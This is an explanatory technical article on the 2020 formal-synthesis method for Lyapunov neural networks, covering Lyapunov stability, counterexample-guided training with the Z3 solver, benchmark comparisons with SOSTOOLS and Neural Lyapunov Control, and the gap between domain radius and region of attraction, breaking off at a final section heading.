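# Formal synthesis of Lyapunov neural networks: the 2020 method of Abate, Ahmed, Giacobbe and Peruffo

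## Proving stability with a Lyapunov function, and what the 2020 paper claimed

Formal synthesis of Lyapunov neural networks is a method for proving that a system described by differential equations settles at a rest point. It trains a small neural network to serve as a Lyapunov function, a function of the system's state whose value falls as the system moves, and uses a logic solver to check the network at every point of a chosen region. Alessandro Abate, Daniele Ahmed, Mirco Giacobbe and Andrea Peruffo published the method in 2020. It belongs to control engineering, where engineers need to know whether a system such as a pendulum, drone or walking robot will return to where it was after a small push.

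### Stability and the Lyapunov conditions

A system of differential equations, written x' = f(x), gives the rate of change of several quantities in terms of their current values. The state x is a list of n numbers, and the vector field f assigns a velocity to every state. For a pendulum, the state consists of the angle and the angular velocity. A trajectory is the path the system follows from a given starting state. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. By convention, we place the equilibrium at the origin, since a shift of coordinates can always move it there.

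*Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) formally defines asymptotic stability by two requirements. First, for every distance ε > 0, there must be a distance δ > 0 such that trajectories starting within δ of the origin stay within ε of it. Second, trajectories that start close enough to the origin must converge to it. With convergence alone, a system could travel far from the origin before returning. Stability is global if trajectories converge from every starting state and local if they converge only from nearby ones.

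The obvious way to test this is to solve the equations and look at the trajectories, but most non-linear systems have no solution that anyone can write down. The method that Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in a doctoral dissertation of 1892 avoids solving them. It needs a smooth function V, defined on a domain D around the origin, that meets these conditions:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D
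- V-dot(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other x in D

V-dot is the derivative of V along the system's trajectories. The formula contains only the gradient of V and the vector field f, so one can compute V-dot without knowing any trajectories. If some V passes all three tests, the origin is asymptotically stable.

For the system x' = −x, the function V = x² proves that the origin is asymptotically stable. V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and its derivative along trajectories, 2x · (−x) = −2x², is negative everywhere except at the origin. The explicit solution, x(t) = x(0)e^(−t), confirms this, but the proof doesn't require solving the equation. V also grows without bound as |x| does, so the stability is global.

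V is usually thought of as energy. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, works through the damped pendulum, whose total energy changes at the rate −b times the squared angular velocity, where b is the damping. Friction drains energy, so the pendulum comes to rest. The energy does not quite satisfy the third condition, because its rate of change is zero at the top of each swing, when the pendulum is momentarily still. LaSalle's theorem can be used to prove that the pendulum comes to rest despite these moments. A function with a strictly negative derivative would not require the theorem, but it is harder to find.

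A Lyapunov function can also be used to estimate the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium. A sublevel set of V contains all states at which V is at most some fixed value. Because V decreases along trajectories, a trajectory that starts in a bounded sublevel set inside D stays there and converges to the origin. Tedrake's example is x' = −x + x³ with V = x²/2. Here V-dot = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1. Every starting point strictly between −1 and 1 therefore leads to the origin. The estimate is exact because −1 and 1 are themselves equilibria.

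In more than one dimension, the guaranteed part of the region of attraction can be much smaller than the domain D. Suppose V = x² + 100y² passes the three tests on the disc of radius 1. A trajectory that starts at (0, 0.9), where V = 81, could leave the disc near (1, 0), where V is about 1, even though V decreases the whole way. The sublevel sets that fit inside the disc are ellipses a tenth as tall as they are wide, and the tests guarantee convergence only from states inside those ellipses.

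### Why a Lyapunov function is hard to find

Finding a Lyapunov function is routine for a linear system x' = Ax, where A is a matrix. A stable linear system always has a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, and P comes from solving PA + AᵀP = −Q for any positive definite Q. Grande, Peruffo and colleagues (2023) state in *Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control* that no general method is known for non-linear systems. Mathematicians proved in the mid-1900s that every stable system has a Lyapunov function, but their theorems are of little practical help in finding one.

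Part of the difficulty is computational. Ahmadi and Parrilo showed that deciding whether a system with cubic polynomial equations is asymptotically stable is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm works for all cases unless P = NP. Even checking a candidate Lyapunov function is hard, because testing whether a polynomial of degree four ever goes negative is already NP-hard.

Polynomials are the natural family to search, and some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function at all. The standard example, which the 2020 authors also used to demonstrate their method, is

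x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

The system is globally asymptotically stable. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) proves this with the function V = log(1 + x²) + y², and also shows that no ratio of polynomials can prove it. The explicit solution suggests that this is because x can grow exponentially before it decays. From the starting point (1, 10), x climbs to about 810 before it turns back towards zero, and the sublevel sets of a polynomial cannot contain such excursions over the whole plane.

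The same system is easier to handle on a bounded domain. With V = x² + y², the derivative is −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², which stays negative out to a radius of about 2.6 but not everywhere beyond it. A better polynomial works on a larger domain, so the practical question is how large a domain a method can cover. Shrinking the domain does not always help, though. Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that stable homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree, always have a polynomial Lyapunov function. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) disproves this with a cubic system in two variables, and also rules out real-analytic Lyapunov functions on any neighbourhood of the origin, however small.

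### Earlier methods, and what the 2020 authors held against them

The oldest method is to construct V by hand, usually from physical insight about energy, which gives an ordinary mathematical proof. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues criticize this method for the expertise and manual effort it requires.

For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares optimisation automates the search for a Lyapunov function. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative. Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the test is stricter than it needs to be, but a computer can carry it out efficiently. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix. Finding such a Q is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem.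 *SOSTOOLS* (Papachristodoulou, Prajna and colleagues, 2013), the user's guide to a free MATLAB toolbox, explains how to apply this to stability. The user supplies the vector field and the degree of V, and the software looks for coefficients that make both V (minus a small positive term) and −V-dot sums of squares. One of the guide's examples is x' = −x³ + y, y' = −x − y. With V = x² + y², the cross terms cancel and −V-dot = 2x⁴ + 2y², which is a sum of squares.

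Abate, Ahmed, Giacobbe and Peruffo objected that the procedure is numerically unsound, meaning that it can report a false result as proved. Semidefinite solvers compute with rounded numbers, so the V they return may satisfy the conditions only approximately. The makers of SOSTOOLS themselves warned that the solvers can be unreliable on ill-conditioned problems, and that users may need to check that a decomposition is not an artefact of roundoff. Their 2013 version had an experimental option that converts the answer to exact fractions, but only for testing a given polynomial, not for the Lyapunov search. Abate and colleagues extended the objection to methods based on linear programming and on partial differential equations. In *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025) still described numerical synthesis methods as "generally unsound".

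How much can a rounding error matter? Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers*, give a good example:

x' = −x − 1.5x²y³, y' = −y³ + 0.5x³y².

For V = ax² + by², the derivative is −2ax² − 2by⁴ + (b − 3a)x³y³. The last term can be positive, and far from the origin it outgrows the others, so V works on the whole plane only if b is exactly 3a. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, returned a = 1.00066 and b = 2.99934, which is close to the right answer but invalid. SOSTOOLS came much closer with a = 0.4707 and b = 1.412, and its function is valid up to a radius of 68. Z3, a solver that works with exact numbers, returned a = 1/3 and b = 1, which is correct everywhere.

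Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula, here one about real numbers, can be satisfied. Ahmed and colleagues built a method around it. They fix a template, a polynomial form for V with unknown coefficients. One program proposes coefficients, and Z3 searches for a counterexample, a state at which the resulting V breaks the conditions. Each counterexample adds a constraint on the next proposal. If Z3 proves that none exists, V is correct. The proposing program can be Gurobi or Z3 itself, and its rounding errors don't affect the correctness of the result because Z3 checks V exactly afterwards. The tests used 100 random linear systems of each size, with a limit of three minutes per run. On the ten-dimensional systems, the version with Gurobi finished 95 and the all-Z3 version 93. The conditions were slightly weaker than the three listed above, since V-dot could be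 zero as well as negative.

The search still depended on a template. Somebody has to choose the form of V, and a search with the wrong form fails even if the system is stable. Ahmed and colleagues set the degree of V by a rule of thumb based on the degree of the system. No such rule can be reliable in general, since Ahmadi and Parrilo constructed stable cubic systems in two variables for which the lowest workable degree is arbitrarily high. At the end of their paper, Ahmed and colleagues suggested using a neural network to generate candidates for V and the SMT solver to check them as the next step.

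Chang, Roohi and Gao had already combined the two in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), first presented at a conference in 2019. They train a network to serve as V and tune a controller at the same time. They sample states from the domain and penalise the network wherever V is negative or V-dot is positive. The solver dReal then searches the whole domain for violations, and they add any it finds to the training set. dReal can handle sines, exponentials and the network's tanh functions, which Z3 cannot fully do, but it tolerates a small numerical error δ. A violation it reports may therefore be spurious, though its report that none exists is reliable.

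This tolerance causes trouble near the origin, where V and V-dot both approach zero and a tiny margin is hard to tell from a violation. Chang and colleagues therefore leave a small ball around the origin out of the check. This proves practical stability, meaning that trajectories end up close to the equilibrium and stay there, but it doesn't prove that they converge to it. Chang and colleagues argued that disturbances inside such a small ball are physically insignificant, which is surely right for many machines. Abate and colleagues still considered practical stability a weaker guarantee than asymptotic stability, and presented the difference as one of the main advantages of their method.

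### The 2020 paper and its claims

The method came largely from the University of Oxford. Abate and Peruffo worked in its Department of Computer Science, and Ahmed was affiliated with both the department and Amazon in London. Giacobbe, whose research lies between formal methods and artificial intelligence, completed a doctorate at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria in 2019, according to *Dr Mirco Giacobbe PhD*, a staff page from Giacobbe's later lectureship at the University of Birmingham.

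Abate, Ahmed, Giacobbe and Peruffo posted a preprint of *Formal synthesis of Lyapunov neural networks* in March 2020 and revised it in June. *IEEE Control Systems Letters* published the peer-reviewed version online on 26 June 2020. The six-page paper is in volume 5, number 3, which is dated July 2021, so some citations give the year as 2021.

The paper deals with autonomous systems, which have no input left to choose. A machine with a fixed controller qualifies, because a single equation x' = f(x) describes the two together. The method analyses such a system but does not design the controller, whereas Chang and colleagues search for a controller and a Lyapunov function together.

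Within that scope the authors made three claims for their method:

1. It establishes asymptotic stability for systems of non-linear differential equations. The proof covers every state in the domain, including those arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.
2. It is sound and automatic. Soundness comes from the SMT solver, which checks the trained network exactly. By "automatic" the authors meant that a general-purpose network replaces the hand-picked template, so that the method "does not rely on user hints".
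3. It "is faster and covers wider domains than other state-of-the-art tools". The tools in question were SOSTOOLS, the template method of Ahmed and colleagues, and Neural Lyapunov Control, and the comparison used four polynomial systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function over the whole space.

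## Running the method: training a network and checking it with a solver

The 2020 method needs no hand-picked template, but the user still supplies the vector field f, the domain D and the size of the network. The method then runs the same kind of loop as the template method of Ahmed and colleagues, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), with a network in place of the fixed polynomial. A learner trains the network until it satisfies the Lyapunov conditions at a finite set of sample points. A verifier then searches all of D for a counterexample, and any it finds is added to the samples for the next round of training.

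### Choosing the network

The network takes the n coordinates of the state as input and outputs one number, V(x). Each of its k hidden layers multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights and applies an activation function σ to every entry:

z₀ = x, zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, k, V(x) = Wₖ₊₁zₖ

Most neural networks also add a constant, called a bias, at each neuron. This one has no biases, and σ(0) = 0, so a zero input gives zero at every layer. The first Lyapunov condition, V(0) = 0, therefore holds for any weights, and neither program has to handle it.

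The activation function must be a polynomial, because Z3 decides questions about polynomials exactly. If f is a polynomial too, so is V-dot. In the experiments of *Formal synthesis of Lyapunov neural networks*, every hidden neuron squares its input. If the output weights are positive, V is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it can't be negative. It can still be zero away from the origin, if some non-zero state makes all the neurons in the last hidden layer output zero. In a network with one hidden layer, this always happens when there are fewer neurons than state variables, and almost never happens otherwise. The second condition, V > 0, therefore takes little training to satisfy, and training can concentrate on V-dot. Abate and colleagues found that this improved training considerably.

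### Training on sample points

The learner starts from random points in D. It keeps the points fixed and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does. The loss at a sample s is

L(s) = LR(V-dot(s) + ε, α) + LR(−V(s) + ε, α)

where LR is the Leaky ReLU function: LR(p, α) = p if p ≥ 0, and αp if p < 0. The first term penalises a positive V-dot and the second a negative V. The slope α is a small positive number, so a point that satisfies a condition earns a small reward.

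For the system from the previous section, x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, the candidate V = x² + y² has V-dot = −2x²(1 − y) − 2y². At the point (10, 2), V-dot is 200 − 8 = 192 and V is 104, so with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.01 the loss is 192.01 − 1.04 = 190.97. At (1, 0), V-dot is −2, V is 1, and the loss is −0.03. Gradient descent will therefore mostly reduce the loss at (10, 2).

*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020), a companion paper on proving that a system avoids an unsafe region, explains why training rewards points that are already right. Without the reward, training stopped as soon as every sample barely passed, and the solver easily refuted the result.

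The offset ε, which Abate and colleagues set to 0.01, adds a small margin to both conditions. Samples very close to the origin can't meet this margin because V and V-dot both shrink to zero there, but the verifier later checks the conditions without it.

The slope α depends on the speed of the system. Abate and colleagues take the sample farthest from the origin, evaluate f there, and round the reciprocal of its size to the nearest power of ten. They don't specify how to measure the size of f, which is a vector, but Euclidean length is the natural choice. On a disc of radius 100, the example system has a speed of about 4,800 at (70, 70), which gives α = 0.0001, but a speed of only 99 at (0, 99), which gives α = 0.01. The slope can therefore differ a hundredfold between two runs on the same problem, depending on where the farthest sample falls.

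The learner also needs V-dot at every sample and every step. It computes the gradient of V from the weight matrices with the chain rule, without symbolic differentiation, and multiplies it by f(x). For one hidden layer of square neurons, the gradient is ∇V(x) = 2W₂ diag(W₁x) W₁.

### Asking the solver for a counterexample

The trained network satisfies the conditions at the samples, which says nothing certain about the points between them. The verifier has to establish that V-dot < 0 and V > 0 at every x in D except the origin. Solvers often struggle with large statements about all x, so the verifier negates the statement and asks Z3 two smaller questions:

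- Is there an x in D, other than 0, with V-dot(x) ≥ 0?
- Is there an x in D, other than 0, with V(x) ≤ 0?

For each question, Z3 returns either a point that satisfies it or "unsat", meaning that no such point exists. Two "unsat" results prove that V is a Lyapunov function on D. For V = x² + y² on the disc of radius 100, the first question has many solutions, including (10, 2).

The trained weights are constants in these questions. Training produces decimals with many digits, which can slow an exact solver badly. In the barrier certificate experiments, SOSTOOLS found candidates for five systems, but Z3 ran out of time on three of them. The candidates' coefficients had many digits and very different magnitudes. Fossil, the software that grew out of the 2020 method, therefore rounds the coefficients to a chosen precision before the check. Z3 then proves the conditions for the rounded function,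 so the rounding can't invalidate the proof. The user must keep the rounded function as the certificate rather than the original network.

### Retraining and stopping

If Z3 returns a counterexample, the verifier adds it to the samples along with 20 random points from its neighbourhood. With only one or two new points, the learner tends to overfit them, and the next counterexample turns up right beside the last. The extra points need not be counterexamples, and they can't lead to a false proof because they only affect training.

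Later versions of the loop add further searches for counterexamples. The companion paper on barrier certificates follows the gradient from the nearby points towards states where the violation is worse, which takes much less computation than using the solver to find more solutions one by one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) adds points from three numerical searches to those from the solver.

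The loop stops when Z3 proves that no counterexample exists. Abate and colleagues also limited the loop to 100 iterations and verification to 30 seconds. A run that hits either limit does not show whether the system is stable.

### The example by hand

Abate and colleagues demonstrated the loop on this system over the disc of radius 100. They used two hidden neurons and fixed both output weights at 1, so that

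V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)².

The run succeeded in the third iteration, after two counterexamples. The problem is small enough to work out which weights can succeed.

Expanding the squares gives V = ax² + bxy + cy², with a = w₁² + w₃², b = 2(w₁w₂ + w₃w₄) and c = w₂² + w₄². More neurons add more squares, but the sum still has only three coefficients. A layer of 200 neurons has 400 weights for this system but can represent only the same functions as a layer of two. In n dimensions, a single layer of square neurons computes a quadratic form with n(n + 1)/2 coefficients, the same kind of function engineers use for linear systems. A second such layer raises the degree to four.

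Start with b = 0. The derivative is

V-dot = 2ax²(y − 1) − 2cy²

and it can be positive only where y > 1. There, V-dot is negative exactly when

c/a > x²(y − 1)/y².

On a disc of radius γ, x² can be as large as γ² − y². The factor (y − 1)/y² is greatest at y = 2, where it equals 1/4. At the point on the rim with y = 2, the requirement becomes

c/a > (γ² − 4)/4 = γ²/4 − 1.

For a large disc this is almost exactly the worst point, and c/a = γ²/4 is always enough. On the disc of radius 100, c/a must exceed about 2,499, so V = x² + 2500y² works.

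Adding a cross term bxy to V doesn't help, because it contributes bxy(y − 2) to V-dot, which is zero at y = 2. The bound γ²/4 − 1 therefore applies to every quadratic form, and so to every network with one hidden layer of square neurons.

The bound explains much of the difficulty of wide domains. The weights on y must be roughly γ/2 times as large as those on x, which is about 5 times for radius 10, 50 times for radius 100, and 250 times for radius 500. Training normally starts from random weights of similar size, so it must change their ratio a great deal. At first, many samples are useful for this, since V = x² + y² violates the V-dot condition on about 45% of the disc of radius 100. As c/a grows, the violations shrink to two slivers near (100, 2) and (−100, 2). At c/a = 2,000, which is still too low, the slivers cover just under a thousandth of the disc, so a thousand random samples would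 include about one point in them.

The solver is most useful here because it finds a violation however small the region. But some counterexamples rule out more candidates than others. The point (10, 2) rules out only candidates with c/a ≤ 25. The learner could then propose V = x² + 30y², which fails at (20, 2), where V-dot = 560. A counterexample near the rim would have ruled out both candidates.

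Two neurons represent x² + 2500y² exactly, so the explanation here can't be the one Abate and colleagues suggested, that a network with few neurons may lack the flexibility for a large domain. Extra neurons don't enlarge the set of functions the network can represent, though they may well make training easier.

No choice of a, b and c works on the whole plane, because the bound grows with γ. The known global Lyapunov function, V = ln(1 + x²) + y², avoids the problem by growing very slowly in x. At x = 100, the logarithm contributes 9.2 where x² would contribute 10,000. With u = x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1, its derivative is

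V-dot = −2(u − uy + y²).

The bracket is a quadratic in y with discriminant u² − 4u. The discriminant is negative whenever x ≠ 0, so the bracket is then positive for every y. When x = 0, V-dot is −2y².

A network with polynomial activations always computes a polynomial, and no polynomial of any degree can replace the logarithm. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) proves this by comparing V at two points. The explicit solution of the system, given in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, makes the idea easy to see. A trajectory that starts at (k, k) reaches (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) at time ln k, and V must be lower there than at the start. But the value of a polynomial at (k, k) grows only like a power of k, while its value at (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) grows exponentially. For large k the polynomial has increased. (If it happens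 not to vary with x along the line y = 1, the same argument works along another line.)

Ahmadi and Parrilo cite a theorem by Peet that guarantees a polynomial Lyapunov function on any compact set for polynomial systems that converge exponentially near the origin. This function needn't be quadratic, so the user may still have to choose a deeper network.

### Why the answer is sound, and why there may be none

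As in the template method, the solver's check is exact, so the learner's errors cannot make the result unsound. The proof still depends on the solver being free of bugs and on the formula describing the intended system.

Abate and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can run forever. D contains infinitely many points, and each counterexample rules out only some of the possible weights. In the example, if each retraining raised c/a just enough to satisfy the latest counterexample, the ratio could keep rising without ever passing 2,499. The margin ε and the 20 extra points make this less likely, but not impossible. Gradient descent can also get stuck before it satisfies all the samples.

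Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, even near the origin. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives an example of degree seven in two variables, and *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* gives a cubic one. On either system, the loop would fail with every polynomial network on every domain, however small. Both systems are unusual, because a quadratic Lyapunov function always exists on some small enough domain if the linear approximation at the origin is stable.

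### Exact and delta-complete solvers

For polynomials, Z3's procedure is sound and complete. An "unsat" result proves that no counterexample exists, any counterexample it returns is real, and given enough time it always returns one or the other. Chang and colleagues used the solver dReal, which meets a weaker standard defined by Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. Given a formula and a small positive number δ, a delta-complete solver reports either that the formula has no solution or that a slightly loosened version of it has one. For the first Lyapunov question, it reports either that no x in the domain has V-dot ≥ 0 or that some x has V-dot ≥ −δ.

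The second answer may be a false alarm. For the system x' = −x, y' = −y with V = x² + y², the derivative of V is −2(x² + y²), so V is a valid Lyapunov function. But with δ = 10⁻⁶, every state within about 0.0007 of the origin satisfies the loosened condition, and the solver may report any of them as a counterexample. These false counterexamples do no harm as training points, but they can keep the loop running after it has found a valid V.

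This is why users of dReal remove a small ball from the domain and prove only practical stability. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, remove a ball of radius 0.01 from a disc of radius 1 in their example. Users of Z3 don't have to remove the ball. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* recovers asymptotic stability by proving stability near the origin separately and using the solver only outside a small ball. Solvers that work with intervals are still prone to fail at the boundary of the ball.

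Exact checking takes a lot of computation. *SC-Square* (2022), an overview of research that combines computer algebra with satisfiability solving, describes how the procedure behind Z3 adapts cylindrical algebraic decomposition. This technique divides space into finitely many cells within which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point per cell settles the question for every point. To find the cells, the algorithm eliminates one variable at a time. Each elimination can roughly square the number of polynomials, so ten polynomials could become a hundred million after three eliminations.

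The worst-case running time is thus doubly exponential in the number of variables. No implementation of the full decomposition can avoid this, because, as *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (2020) explains, some problems have solutions that take doubly exponentially many symbols to write down. Z3 tries to build only the parts it needs. The verifier's problems are also easier, since it only has to decide whether a satisfying point exists. According to *Ranking Function Synthesis for Linear Lasso Programs* (2014), such problems can be solved in singly exponential time in theory, but cylindrical algebraic decomposition has been the most successful method in practice.

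The number of state variables therefore matters more than almost anything else. The degree of V matters too, because deeper networks give the solver higher powers to handle. The companion paper on barrier certificates alternates linear and polynomial layers to add depth without raising the degree as much. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2026), a later paper on the same software, still names SMT solving as the limit on scale, mainly because of dimension. The largest system in its results has eight variables.

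## Judging the result: the benchmarks and what a certificate proves

*Formal synthesis of Lyapunov neural networks* contains two experiments. In the first, Abate and colleagues varied the size of the network and the radius of the domain on one system. In the second, they compared their method with three others on four systems. In both, they treated a wider domain as a better result. But a valid Lyapunov function V on a wide domain doesn't mean that the system converges from every starting state in it, and on one of the four benchmarks the system never converges from most starting states in the domain.

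### Network size and radius

The first experiment used the example from the previous section, x' = −x + xy, y' = −y. Abate and colleagues tried all 66 combinations of eleven networks and discs of six radii. Six networks had one hidden layer, with 2 to 200 neurons, and five had two. The table gives the total time in seconds for seven of the networks. A dash means the run hit one of its limits.

| Radius | 2 neurons | 5 | 50 | 200 | 5 + 2 (two layers) | 10 + 5 | 100 + 50 |
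| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.63 | 11.41 | 0.56 | 2.28 | 9.74 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 2.99 | 63.03 | 8.86 | 5.64 | 59.28 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 2.27 | 7.02 | 110.25 | 121.30 | 3.26 | 158.09 |
| 100 | 3.68 | 1.90 | 11.46 | 119.40 | – | 222.12 | – |
| 200 | 48.17 | 23.10 | 30.89 | 301.71 | – | – | – |
| 500 | – | 70.65 | 12.01 | 371.65 | – | – | – |

The one-layer networks succeeded in 35 of 36 cases. The two-layer networks succeeded in 16 of 30, and never at radius 200 or 500. The fastest result at radius 500 took 12.01 seconds, using a single layer of 50 neurons.

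The two-layer networks failed even though they can represent a valid Lyapunov function. If V is a Lyapunov function then so is V², because the derivative of V² is 2V · V-dot. Even the smallest two-layer network can compute (x² + 62,500y²)² exactly, and this function is valid at radius 500. Either training didn't find such a function or Z3 couldn't check the candidate in time. The second layer makes both training and checking harder, since it raises the degree of V-dot from three to five. Abate and colleagues concluded that one layer suits this system best, though they called deeper networks promising.

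Among the one-layer networks, the fastest had two neurons up to radius 50, five at 100 and 200, and fifty at 500, where the two-neuron network timed out. Two neurons can already represent every quadratic form, as the previous section showed, so a lack of flexibility can't explain this pattern. Extra neurons may have made training easier, or the pattern may be partly luck.

Chance clearly affected the times. With 100 neurons, the method took 166 seconds at radius 200 but only 34 at radius 500. With 50 neurons, it took 31 and 12 seconds respectively. Any function that is valid on the larger disc is also valid on the smaller one, so the larger problem can't be easier in itself. The initial weights and samples are random, and Abate and colleagues mention no repeated runs. When Edwards and colleagues later tested Fossil, they ran every benchmark with ten random seeds. On this same system, with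 five neurons, Fossil's first version took between 0.04 and 1.58 seconds, a fortyfold spread. A twofold or threefold difference between single runs in the 2020 results therefore means little.

### The comparison with other methods

For the second experiment, Abate and colleagues chose four polynomial systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function over the whole space. They enlarged the domain until each method failed, and reported the largest radius and the time taken.

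| System | 2020 method | Neural Lyapunov Control | Template method | SOSTOOLS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: x' = −x + xy, y' = −y | 12.01 s, radius 500 | 6.28 s, radius 1 | 0.22 s, radius 1 | 6.67 s, radius 800 |
| B: x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y | 0.29 s, radius 100 | 5.45 s, radius 1 | 0.30 s, radius 1 | 7.76 s, radius 25 |
| C: x' = −x, y' = −2y + 0.1xy² + z, z' = −z − 1.5y | 0.32 s, radius 1,000 | 54.12 s, radius 1 | 2.22 s, radius 1 | 11.80 s, check timed out |
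| D: x' = −3x − 0.1xy³, y' = −y + z, z' = −z | 33.27 s, radius 1,000 | 37.80 s, radius 1 | 0.42 s, radius 1 | 9.65 s, check timed out |

The domains covered only the positive orthant, the part of the space where no coordinate is negative. For Neural Lyapunov Control, the domain also left out a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin.

Abate and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method works "faster and over wider spatial domains than the alternatives". The claim about domains holds on all four systems against Neural Lyapunov Control and the template method, which both timed out beyond radius 1. The comparison with SOSTOOLS is mixed. The 2020 method reached four times the radius SOSTOOLS did on system B, but on system A SOSTOOLS reached a radius of 800, compared with 500 for the 2020 method, and took about half the time. Z3 had checked the SOSTOOLS function on that domain, so the usual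 objection about rounding errors doesn't apply to it. On systems C and D, Z3 timed out while checking the functions that SOSTOOLS returned, so it is unknown whether they were valid. Abate and colleagues attribute these timeouts to ill-conditioned coefficients.

The claim about speed is harder to judge because the times were measured at different radii. The 2020 method was faster than Neural Lyapunov Control on three of four systems. The template method was much faster on systems A and D and practically tied on B, but only at radius 1. This comparison can be unfair to the 2020 method. In the first experiment, it solved system A at radius 10 in 0.06 seconds with two neurons, less time than the template method needed at radius 1.

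But the 12.01 seconds for system A is also a favourable choice. It matches the time of the fastest of the eleven networks in the first experiment, which had 50 neurons, and a user wouldn't know beforehand to pick that size. The other networks that succeeded at radius 500 took between 34 and 372 seconds. It's unclear which domain the 12.01 seconds refers to, since the first experiment used whole discs and the second only the positive quarter.

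With only three variables, Z3's checking already took nearly all of the running time (0.29 of 0.32 seconds on system C and 33.11 of 33.27 seconds on system D). On the two-variable systems, it took less than a third.

Abate and colleagues make more careful claims in the paper's conclusion than in its abstract. They conclude that their method was faster than Neural Lyapunov Control, covered wider domains than Neural Lyapunov Control and the template method, and gave stronger guarantees than Neural Lyapunov Control and SOSTOOLS. The results mostly support these more careful claims, but four systems with two or three variables, with apparently one run on each, are weak evidence for ranking the tools in general.

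### Why a valid V does not cover the whole domain

According to Abate and colleagues, a system with a Lyapunov function V on D is "asymptotically stable within D". But a valid V guarantees convergence to the origin only from its bounded sublevel sets inside D, and trajectories that start elsewhere in D may never converge.

García and Agamennoni (2010), in *Attraction and Stability of Nonlinear Ode's using Continuous Piecewise Linear Approximations*, remark that classical Lyapunov functions only prove that a region of attraction exists, but do not provide it. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), two of whom developed the 2020 method, similarly write in *A General Verification Framework for Dynamical and Control Models via Certificate Synthesis* that a Lyapunov function in general gives no information about the region's size or shape.

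System B shows how large the gap can be. The example that follows is a calculation from the equations printed in the 2020 paper, rather than a published criticism. Take V = x² + 10⁸y². Its derivative is

V-dot = −2x² + 4x³y − 2 · 10⁸y².

For any fixed nonzero x, this is a quadratic in y, and it is negative for every y as long as x⁴ < 10⁸, that is, |x| < 100. On the disc of radius 100, |x| reaches 100 only where y = 0, and V-dot there is −2x², which is also negative. So V meets all the conditions on the disc, including the quarter of it that Abate and colleagues checked.

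Now start the system at (2, 1). The product u = xy changes at the rate

u' = x'y + xy' = 2u(u − 1).

u starts at 2, so it grows, and the solution is u = 1/(1 − e²ᵗ/2), which becomes infinite at t = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. By then y has only fallen to about 0.71, so x must have gone to infinity. V decreases while the trajectory is in the disc, from 100,000,004 at the start to about 51 million at the rim. The trajectory still leaves the disc because V is so much steeper in y than in x that a small drop in y can offset the effect of a huge rise in x on V.

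The same equation shows that the region of attraction is exactly the set where xy < 1. Trajectories that start in this set converge to the origin. If xy starts at 1, it stays at 1 while x grows without limit, and if xy starts above 1, x becomes infinite in finite time. The region of attraction covers only about 0.13% of the positive quarter of the disc of radius 100.

V proves convergence to the origin only from its largest sublevel set inside the disc. This is the ellipse V ≤ 10,000, which extends 100 to either side of the origin but only 0.01 above and below it, and covers one ten-thousandth of the disc. Abate and colleagues don't print the weights of their trained network, but no network with one hidden layer of square neurons can do better. Its output can be scaled to V = x² + bxy + cy². On the curve xy = 1, the cross term contributes nothing to V-dot because the derivative of xy is zero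 there, so V-dot = 2x² − 2c/x². This is negative only if c > x⁴. The curve meets the rim of the disc where x is almost exactly 100, so c must be at least about 10⁸. An ellipse of this form is √c times as wide as it is tall, so it can't rise above about 0.01 and still fit in the disc.

The radius is therefore a poor measure of success on this system. On a disc of radius γ, c must be about γ⁴, so the ellipse has a height of about 1/γ and an area of at most about π. At radius 1, V = x² + y² already guarantees convergence from the entire unit disc, whose area is also π. Increasing the radius from 1 to 100 makes the guaranteed set longer and thinner but doesn't increase its area.

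System A behaves better because all its trajectories converge. Even so, a one-layer network guarantees convergence only up to a height of about 2. Increasing the domain's radius from 10 to 500 widens the guaranteed set but leaves its height about the same.

Chang and colleagues called the region of attraction "the most practically important performance metric" for a stabilising controller. To enlarge it, they added a loss term that regulates how quickly V increases with the radius of its level sets. The 2020 comparison used the radius of the checked domain instead, so it can't show which method guaranteed convergence from the larger set.

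### Checking only the positive orthant

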